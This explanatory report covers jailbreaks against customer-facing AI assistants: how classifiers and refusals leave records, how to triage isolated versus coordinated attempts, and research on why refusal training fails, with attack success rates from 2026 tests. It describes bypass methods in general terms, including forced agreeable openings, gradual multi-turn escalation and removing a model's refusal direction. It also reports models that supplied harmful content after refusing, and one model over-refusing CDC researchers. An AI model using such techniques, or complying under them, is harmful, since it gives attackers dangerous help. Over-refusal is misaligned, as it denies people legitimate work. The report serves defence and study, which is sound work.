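# Jailbreaks against customer-facing AI assistants: bypassed refusals, classifier alerts, and telling coordinated campaigns from isolated attempts

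## What a jailbreak is and where it shows in a customer-facing assistant

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model does something its makers wanted it to refuse. The word comes from smartphones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions from a device. To jailbreak a language model, an attacker usually types text into the same box as every other user, without removing anything or breaking any code. Some people say "bypass" instead, and Anthropic's statement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. A bypass output is an answer that the model gives although its safeguards should have stopped it.

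Most people use these models through a product run by another company, called the deployer. For example, a bank or a retailer pays a model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to use a model in an assistant for its own customers. A jailbreak of that assistant can leave traces at both companies, but neither has all of them. Whoever finds a run of strange conversations has to do triage, which means making a first assessment of whether the problem is real, how severe it is and how urgent it is. This includes checking whether any attempt succeeded and whether the attempts came from one bored customer, many people who read the same post, or a single organised group.

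### One message, step by step

A shop that sells pool and garden chemicals might run an assistant on its website. A customer could ask it for a poison recipe by presenting the request as part of a story.

The shop's software first combines the customer's message with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions on the assistant's purpose, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. At this point, only the shop has a record, which consists of the message text and a customer or session number. Anthropic advises deployers to consider requiring customers to have an account and, for tighter control, limiting them to a fixed set of prompts or to the business's existing body of knowledge. A shop that confined its assistant to product sheets would have much less to worry about, but the assistant would be much less engaging.

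The input classifier comes next. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that scores requests or answers for signs of harm or of a jailbreak. When a score passes a threshold, the system records an alert, whether or not it also blocks the message. Microsoft, which hosts AI models on its Azure cloud, offers a classifier called Prompt Shields. It covers four classes of attempt by the customer: requests to drop the rules, fake conversations pasted into a single message, role-play, and encoded text. For each request it returns two values, "detected" and "filtered", because the deployer can set it either to block or only to annotate. In Microsoft's sample record, "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, so the classifier recognised an attempt but the message still went to the model. The "Jailbreak" alert that reaches a company's security staff can mean something different, because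 Microsoft describes it as notice of an attempt that Prompt Shields blocked.

If nothing stops the message, the outcome depends on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. When that training works, the customer sees a polite refusal. This is one of the harder outcomes to count because, according to *Handle streaming refusals* in Anthropic's technical documentation, the model's own refusals come back as standard text, unmarked, just like an answer about chlorine tablets. An Anthropic billing guide from June 2026 described a marker on both kinds of refusal, so deployers should check what they receive. A shop that wants to know how often its assistant refuses may have to search its transcripts.

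An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. When a classifier blocks a request or an answer, it leaves a more detailed record. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the deployer receives a stop reason of "refusal", usually a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation. The category identifies the subject of the request or answer, but not the method used. A customer who bluntly asks for malware and one who hides the same request in a screenplay can produce identical records, so a classifier block doesn't prove that anyone tried a jailbreak.

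These blocks are also easy to undercount. Anthropic warns that deployers who monitor only error rates will miss them, because the interface returns them as successful responses. If a deployer has set up a second model to answer requests that the first model's classifier blocks, the service may also send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour after a block. Those turns add no new block record unless the second model also declines, so one recorded block may represent many attempts by the same customer.

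Some providers then run a slower review. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it runs more powerful classifiers offline to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Microsoft scores patterns of use by how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the conduct looks deliberate, and it gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of a deliberate sign. An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged text, and employees may step in where the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold. If the review confirms abuse, the deployer gets an email.

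Stateful monitoring uses stored history from earlier messages, sessions or accounts. The standard example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A reviewer who saw only one variation would have little evidence of an attack.

The last step is action against accounts. The shop can warn, throttle or suspend its customer. Microsoft gives deployers on its cloud an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each user, but tells them to check it against other signals before acting. The model provider can also act against the deployer itself. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it cuts the whole organisation off from the model. It can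 block one end customer instead, but only if the deployer sends a stable identifier for each. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers policy violations generally, so it can't be used to count jailbreakers.

### Who can see what

The pool shop can read everything its customers typed to its assistant, and it can often identify them from a login, a payment card or a delivery address. It can't see what the same people typed into an airline's assistant.

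The provider, by contrast, handles traffic from many businesses and often cannot tell one shop's customers apart. OpenAI asks deployers, but does not require them, to send a hash of each user's username or email address (a scrambled string that stands for a person without naming them), or a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Someone who uses two shops' assistants will probably appear as two unrelated strings, unless both shops hash the same detail in the same way. A visitor without a login may appear as a new string at every visit.

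This matters most for account linking, which means using shared traces such as payment details, network or timing to infer that several accounts belong to one actor. The deployer has the payment details, while the provider sees activity across many deployers.

When a business runs an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft does the monitoring that OpenAI would otherwise do. Prompts and answers do not go to OpenAI. Microsoft holds the monitoring data, and its reviewers can read only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

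Retention settings determine how much past activity can be reviewed. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs, but they are then responsible for policing their own users. The drawback is that safety systems compatible with this option have assessed each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a partial remedy in August, an automated process that connects related interactions while the content stays under the customer's control. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

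Anthropic is stricter with its strongest models, requiring at least 30 days' data retention by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes temporary exceptions for eligible customers and a system, due in phases from autumn 2026, that would let businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud. Both companies are moving some of the evidence, and therefore some of the work of investigating it, to the deployer. A bank with a security team can probably handle that work, but it is less clear that a pool shop could.

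### Things that resemble a jailbreak

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded document. The customer who asks for a summary of that material may be innocent. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Suspending an innocent customer punishes the victim, and the business still needs to find the material containing the hidden instructions.

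The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are used inconsistently, so the channel the text came through is a better guide to the type of attack than the label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Simon Willison complained in 2024 that the US standards agency NIST had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Microsoft's "Jailbreak" alert still lists its attack type as "Prompt Injection Attack".

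Ordinary misuse doesn't trigger a refusal that the user has to bypass. For example, a customer might ask for a polite payment reminder for a debt that doesn't exist. The model has no reason to decline, so no safeguard fails and a better jailbreak detector wouldn't help.

People also disagree about how much an attacker must achieve before an attempt counts as a jailbreak. Prompt Shields covers attempts to get round the deployer's instructions as well as the model's safety training, so a customer who tries to talk the pool assistant into writing sonnets might set it off. Anthropic does not try to prevent users from extracting a system prompt, and it publishes its own. When the hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots in June 2026 as proof of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help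 with high-risk activities. A narrow definition suits providers, while a wide one suits people who announce jailbreaks.

Many jailbreak techniques unlock only one behaviour. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on a wide range of harmful requests. Researchers also measure how often a technique works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the assistant answers when the technique is used, as counted by a stated judge.

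Classifiers can also flag harmless requests. A customer who asks which pool chemicals are unsafe to store together could trigger a classifier for chemical harm. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. An extra safety check is even weaker evidence of misuse than a classifier alert. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of one does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

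A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of its alerts caused by real attacks. A classifier can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision if real attacks are rare.

### Four ways an attempt can end

| Outcome | What the customer gets | What the deployer has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A polite no | A transcript, often with no marker |
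| A classifier blocks | A notice, or another model's answer | A block record, usually with a policy category |
| The model answers and a classifier flags it | The bypass output | A transcript, and an alert at the deployer, the provider or both |
| The model answers and no classifier flags it | The bypass output | A transcript |

A refused jailbreak attempt and an unnoticed successful one can both leave only a transcript that nobody has a reason to open. A flag doesn't show whether the jailbreak worked, either. If Prompt Shields detects an attempt and lets it through, the model may still have refused, and somebody has to read the answer to find out.

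The system writes an alert only when a classifier's score passes the threshold. An attacker who gets a harmful answer out of a guarded assistant has persuaded the model and also kept that score low, so the bypass leaves no alert. A week without alerts may therefore have had no attacks or a successful one. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that a gap in a classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before any reviewer sees the first.

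Such gaps are found in other ways, including offline review, user complaints and outside research. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and the related, restricted model Mythos 5 for all users. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic judged the behaviour borderline because weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

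### One person, many copiers or one group

An isolated attempt is made by one person and has no link to other attempts. For example, a customer angry about a late delivery might spend an evening trying to make the pool shop's assistant produce something dangerous, then give up. The shop can deal with the account, and it should tell the provider if the assistant produced anything dangerous.

With a copied technique, many unconnected people use a method they found in public. For example, someone posts a role-play script on a forum, and over a weekend 300 customers paste it in. Suspending all 300 does little good while the post stays up. The useful response is to block the technique quickly, since anyone can now obtain it. The severity scale Anthropic has proposed gives a jailbreak its full score for discoverability once it is public.

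In a coordinated campaign, one actor directs the attempts, or several actors plan them together, towards a common aim. For example, a group might open forty accounts, divide a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers elsewhere. If one technique is blocked, the group will probably look for another. Investigators need to preserve logs before the retention period ends, link the accounts and involve the provider, which may have the same group's traffic from other businesses. OpenAI includes coordination across accounts among the risks that may be visible only when someone looks at many interactions together.

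The wording of messages can mislead people about whether jailbreak attempts are coordinated. Three hundred pasted copies of a forum script look far more alike than messages from forty accounts working on different parts of a plan, yet only the forty accounts share an aim. Mistaking the copiers for a campaign wastes an investigation and may get harmless hobbyists reported to the police. A business can also easily miss a real campaign in good faith. If five of the forty accounts use a pool shop's assistant, the shop may record five isolated attempts, and its own records may contain no evidence that they are connected.

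## Experiments on why refusal training fails and what a bypass yields

If no classifier blocks a harmful request, only refusal training keeps a pool shop's assistant from complying. Developers usually train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it has a strong tendency to refuse. This training doesn't add a separate mechanism that inspects each request, so rewording a request can sometimes get past it.

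The best-known explanations of why refusal training fails date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on experiments with much weaker models than today's. Developers have since fixed some of the problems found in those experiments, and tests from 2026 give some idea of which remain.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered two explanations for why refusal training fails. They called one competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets these goals against each other. A well-known version tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal would then be an odd way to continue.

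Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model may understand a request written in a form it never saw in refusal training. The model's first stage of training uses a vast body of text that includes rare languages and simple codes, while refusal training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They labelled the answers by hand. For every request in their main set, at least one attack worked. Replacing the enthusiastic agreement with a neutral greeting made the attack less effective, which suggests that the agreement helped the attack succeed. Encoded requests failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not decode them, so the stronger models were vulnerable because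 they were more capable. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself.

Developers seem to have dealt with the familiar encodings. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran six fixed disguises, including codes, split-up text and stock role-play, against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. These disguises had been public for years, so the test can't rule out the failures that mismatched generalisation predicts on forms nobody has trained on.

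Attacks that exploit competing objectives have lasted better. Those that still worked in Franco's study gave the model a respectable reason to help, such as research, compliance work or writing a novel. A model that refused every request with such a reason would be useless to real researchers and novelists, so developers can't simply remove the conflict through training.

### Refusals that rest on the first few words

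A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the text before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the same models before that training. The two versions differed mainly in how they began an answer and behaved much alike after that.

Two experiments supported this reading. When the researchers forced a model without safety training to start with a refusal phrase, it usually went on to refuse. When they gave a safety-trained Llama 2 model the first few words of a harmful answer, it continued the answer about half the time. As a remedy, they trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. After that, supplying the start of a harmful answer rarely worked.

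This account helps to explain why telling a model to begin by agreeing is so effective, but it needs revising for current models. In the 2024 experiments, a refusal at the start largely determined the rest of the answer. But Franco read a small random sample of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that in about a fifth of them, the model opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied what the attacker wanted. In one, the model refused on the grounds that the request described emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

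The sample covers one model and one kind of attack, so the fraction may not hold for other models or attacks. Still, a company that counts refusals by searching its transcripts for "I can't help with that" would count some bypass outputs as refusals.

### One direction, then several

A model's internal activity at each layer is a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. They took the difference between the average activity for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones, which gave them a direction in that space. When they removed activity along this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all of their general ability. When they added activity along it, the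 models refused harmless requests too.

Later work found that refusal does not depend only on the "single direction" of the title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner, Geisler and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of relying on averages. They found several that each control refusal, some of them independent of one another. Removing just one can still be enough to break refusal.

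Another 2025 study, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by Zhao, Huang, Wu and colleagues, found separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so defenders might be able to detect jailbreaks by monitoring the harmfulness signal.

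The pool shop's customers can't alter its model's internal activity, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter that model's. Hobbyists use this method, which began as a way to explain refusal, to make and publish "abliterated" versions with the refusals removed. Franco used two of them as automated attackers because an ordinary model might have refused to write the jailbreaks.

### Detecting a jailbreak from internal activity

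Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in eight small open models. They recorded the activity at each layer while the model read jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and stacked the records into a three-way table of prompts, text positions and internal values. They then approximated this table, X, as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r = 1 to 20

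Here aᵣ holds one number per prompt, measuring how strongly it shows pattern r, while bᵣ and cᵣ describe the pattern across text positions and internal values. Each prompt thus gets 20 numbers. A small classifier using only those numbers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, and could do so from the early layers.

Next they tried to use the signal to stop attacks. They chose an abliterated Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so that existing refusals couldn't account for the results. For each prompt, the system estimated the probability of a jailbreak at every layer and skipped the layers where it exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected. The other six harmless prompts produced garbled text, which counted as a successful defence when a jailbreak produced it. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were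 role-play scripts that kept repeating their instructions. Skipping only the attention components, which move information between words, stopped 61 jailbreaks.

The classifier may mostly be recognising the style of jailbreak scripts rather than jailbreaking itself. Three of the eight models were base models, which had no safety training and so no learned refusals to overcome, yet they showed the same separation. The training and test prompts also came from the same public collection, which consists largely of invented personas and orders to ignore the rules. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test prompts refined by an attacking model. A polite request from someone claiming to be a compliance officer would probably be harder to detect.

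The method also requires access to the model's internal activity. The model's provider has this access, and so does a business that runs an open model on its own machines, but a business that uses a provider's model through an API does not.

### Why a gradual conversation can succeed

Some models refuse a direct request but answer it when the conversation builds up to it gradually. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described one version of this attack in 2024 and named it Crescendo. The attacker starts with a general question on the subject, then keeps asking for a little more, building on the model's last answer each time.

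Several things probably help the attacker. No message looks much worse than the one before it. The model also rereads the conversation each time it writes, and a record in which it has already been helpful makes more help the likelier continuation. This resembles the planted opening words in Qi and colleagues' experiment, spread over several turns. The attacker also sees what the model balks at and can change course. (An attacker who splits a task among separate sessions or accounts exploits a different weakness, because no single conversation then contains the whole request.)

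Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, compared single messages with conversations on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 attacks in conversation. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
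| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Conversations did much worse than single messages against all three Nova models, which is a reason for caution. An attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one, so a conversation should do at least as well on the same requests. The most likely reason is that the two sets of requests differed in difficulty. If so, that difference may also explain some of the increase for the other models. Cisco's team also deliberately included prompts that had worked before, and Conley and Chang warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies.

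The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because the model and the evaluation were the same. The conversational success rate fell by about half with reasoning on, when the model works through a problem before it answers. A deployer may decide whether to turn reasoning on based on speed or cost, without knowing that it affects safety. None of the 15 models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, but businesses often keep older and cheaper models in service.

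Cisco researchers also tried gradual steering on questions about biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a July Wall Street Journal account that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about such weapons. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but that figure appears to come from Cisco's May report, where it is the rate for Grok with reasoning off. The July test shows that the approach can work on these three assistants, but not how often. Constantin also reports a case of over-refusal, in which Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

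### Automated attacks on three Anthropic models

Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested newer models than Cisco did. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from malware and child exploitation to insults and bad financial advice. An attacking model rewrote each request, and an automated scorer flagged answers that looked harmful. Five models from five companies then classified the flagged answers, and an answer counted as a successful attack only if at least four of them classified it as harmful.

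Each of the three targets faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the ones that get the most promising answers and rewrites those, for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once to include a plausible reason for asking, and gets no feedback.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
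| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered requests only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered requests only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst. Persuasion worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5, and nearly as often as a full tree search did. On this evidence, a deployer who had tested Fable 5 and assumed that its successor was at least as safe would have been wrong.

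Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and a better attacker could account for part of the gap. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because the success rate for child-safety requests under tree search nearly halved between the two versions, and a stronger attacker should have raised it. Rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would show how much of the gap is due to the attacker, but Franco has not done so.

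The last two rows leave out attempts that received an empty reply. Fable 5 replied with text to only 56.1% of attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered requests, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappears. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals, but Anthropic's models normally decline in ordinary text, so some empty replies may be classifier blocks. If so, part of Fable 5's apparent strength comes from the classifiers around it. The last two rows may also be biased, because the requests they leave out may have been the most dangerous ones.

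Each model's average covers subjects with very different success rates, so a bank and a counselling service could reasonably rank the three models differently. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%.

Attackers didn't need much effort either. In the tree searches against both Fable models, about half of the successes came in the first round.

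### Government investigators with ordinary accounts

In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to the GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, they randomly assigned each assistant to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. Every assistant resisted at some point, by refusing, removing material or suspending the account, but the investigators got round this with what the GAO calls common techniques, which it did not publish. Each assistant produced information that the GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack in under 12 hours of testing.

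The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators tested each assistant only once and did not reveal which one produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

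Drawing on the full report, the consultant Markus Brinsa writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that the investigators first tried ready-made prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four assistants. They succeeded when they improvised follow-up questions based on the assistants' answers. This fits Franco's finding that fixed disguises have mostly stopped working while adaptive attacks have not.

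According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that the test had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have yielded the same material. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that the investigators had used a paid US account, which it treats as lower risk and moderates under different rules. The GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but argues that the assistants assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This is plausible, but the GAO did not have a second team try the same task without AI, so the time saved is an estimate.

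### Why the success rates can't be compared

Franco's 8%, the 25% from Cisco's test of GPT-5.4 and the GAO's four out of four measure different things, so the GAO's higher figure doesn't mean it had the best attackers.

One attempt is a whole search on one request in Franco's tree search, but a single rewritten message in the persuasion test. Cisco counts attacks within conversations, with almost five per conversation on average, while the GAO counts an entire investigation. The choice of unit greatly affects the failure rate. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the GAO's test and found that three, or under 1%, fell short of its current policy, yet the GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes the GAO's Kevin Walsh on a similar review by a company he didn't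 name. He said that of more than 300 prompts, a third drew harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something safer. Walsh remarked that this was almost a demonstration of the safeguards, yet the investigators still got what they wanted.

Persistence accounts for much of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that has failed ten times is probably one of the harder ones. Even so, determined attackers can often succeed eventually when the success rate per message is low.

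The judges differ too. In Franco's panel, the strictest model labeled 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful and the most lenient labeled 66.5%. The success rate against Opus 4.8 would be 10.39% if one vote out of five were enough and 1.37% if the vote had to be unanimous. At the most lenient threshold, Opus 4.8 is less robust than Fable 5.1, which reverses the published order. Conley and Chang took their labels from Cisco's own evaluation system and did not judge the answers again. The GAO relied on human experts, but for only four cases.

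The test setups also differed. Cisco tested models without a deployer's instructions or content filters, whereas the GAO tested the companies' consumer products as sold. Neither setup matches a pool shop's assistant, which may have narrower instructions and extra classifiers but may also run on an older model. Tests of models behind dedicated classifiers also produce different figures.

Comparisons within a single test are safer than comparisons across tests. Franco's results support the claim that Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than Fable 5, subject to the reservation about the attacking model. Cisco's results support the claim that turning on reasoning helped Grok. None of these rates can sensibly be used to estimate the chance that the next customer will jailbreak the shop's assistant.

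### What a bypass output is worth

These success rates mostly count answers that a judge called harmful. A harmful-looking answer can still be useless to an attacker.

Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues took up this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They had tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that worked by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The model did answer, but so vaguely that the answer was of no practical use. They therefore built a set of 313 forbidden requests and a scoring method that asks whether the model refused, how specific its answer is and how convincing it is:

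score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are rescaled to range from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

By this measure, many well-known jailbreaks did poorly. Souly and colleagues also applied jailbreaks to a model that had no refusals to bypass, and the answers often got worse, which suggested that the jailbreaks themselves impaired the model's performance. A model that has to decode a request, stay in character and avoid certain words has less capacity left to answer the question.

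Specific and convincing answers can still be wrong, and researchers can't easily check a recipe for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found a way around this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the results. The tax is the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without refusals

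If a model normally gets 80% of the problems right but only 40% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%, the share of its accuracy that was lost. The largest drop in the study was 92%. But the tax varied widely between techniques that got past refusals about equally often, and some barely reduced accuracy. The average therefore matters less than the tax for a specific technique, since an attacker can choose one with little effect on accuracy.

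The 2026 tests did not measure this tax and provide only indirect evidence about it. Franco's results show that inflated success counts are still a problem. For one type of iterative attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the answers the first scorer had flagged. The panel itself judged whether answers were harmful, not whether they were correct, and Franco warns that it may credit fluent answers that would achieve nothing.

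By contrast, the GAO's experts found that information from four jailbroken assistants was good enough to use. Brinsa notes that the standard was modest, requiring only that a person "would likely be able to carry out" plans made with the information. Investigators did not build a device, and safety concerns and limited time kept them from checking every step. Even so, the information was much more useful than a vague answer to a question in Scots Gaelic.

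There are two likely reasons for the change. First, the disguises that reduce a model's accuracy most, such as codes, are the ones that now fail, while a persuasive request in plain English leaves its accuracy intact. Second, a strong model that loses a third of its accuracy may still give far better answers than the person asking could. So anyone doing triage in 2026 should not assume that a bypass output is worthless, or that it is correct because it reads well. If the subject is dangerous, someone who knows it needs to judge the output.

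### What laboratory rates leave out about real attackers

In an experiment, the laboratory decides how many harmful requests to send. In a shop, that number depends on the customers, and an attack success rate doesn't measure it. If one visitor in a million tries to get a poison recipe from a pool shop's assistant, an 8% success rate would yield far fewer recipes than if one in a hundred tried. Only records of real use can show how many visitors try.

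Franco's tests also gave the attacking model a clear harmful goal for each attempt. A real attacker has to work out what to ask, notice errors and act on the result, and, unlike the model, may lose interest, grow nervous or misunderstand the answer. The GAO's investigators posed as people with little knowledge of AI, but they were professionals who could use their working hours and consult a bomb squad commander. Their success shows that the information was obtainable, but not whether an angry amateur would have recognised a mistake in it.

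On the other hand, real attackers face consequences that laboratory experiments usually leave out. An automated search that sends many variations of one request may work against a model but be very easy for the provider to notice. The GAO's test used real accounts, so it could show such consequences. One company locked the investigators' account, but only after its assistant had provided the information, so the lock would have hindered a later plan more than the first.

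Laboratory tests also provide little evidence about whether attempts belong together, because researchers record each attempt as a separate trial. A provider that didn't know Franco's study was research would have seen hundreds of thousands of attempts on dozens of harmful subjects, all directed by one actor. The attempts would have looked like an enormous coordinated campaign, although nobody behind them wanted to use the answers.

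## Tests of safety classifiers as a barrier

Determined attackers can usually get a model to answer some requests it was trained to refuse, so providers add a separate classifier that checks the conversation. The added protection depends on how developers train the classifier and where they set its threshold.

### From a written policy to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of the process. The Anthropic researchers begin with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the content to restrict and the content to permit. In their chemical weapons example, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. Without the permitted list, a classifier might learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous and block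 harmless questions to a pool shop's assistant.

A model with no refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category. Other steps translate the examples, paraphrase them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an attacking model adds new jailbreak attempts, including long conversations. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. Because the harmful examples are synthetic, developers can respond to a new danger by editing the list of categories and generating more examples, without waiting for real attacks.

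The developers train a language model on all this. The input classifier reads the request and gives one verdict. The output classifier has a harder job, because the customer sees the answer as the model writes it. After every token it has to estimate whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

L = λ × L(next token) + Σ L(y, pₜ), for t = 1 to T

y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. Each term in the sum is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises the classifier for predicting the next token badly, which helps to preserve its existing language ability. Since nobody can undo a decision to stop an answer, the developers gradually replace pₜ during training with the highest estimate so far. A high estimate halfway through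 a harmless answer then keeps adding to the penalty until the answer ends, even if later estimates are lower.

A classifier's catch rate means little without its false positive rate, because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless customers. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

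### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws), helped recruit people to attack the prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No submission got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their submissions.

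The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product and probably harder to jailbreak.

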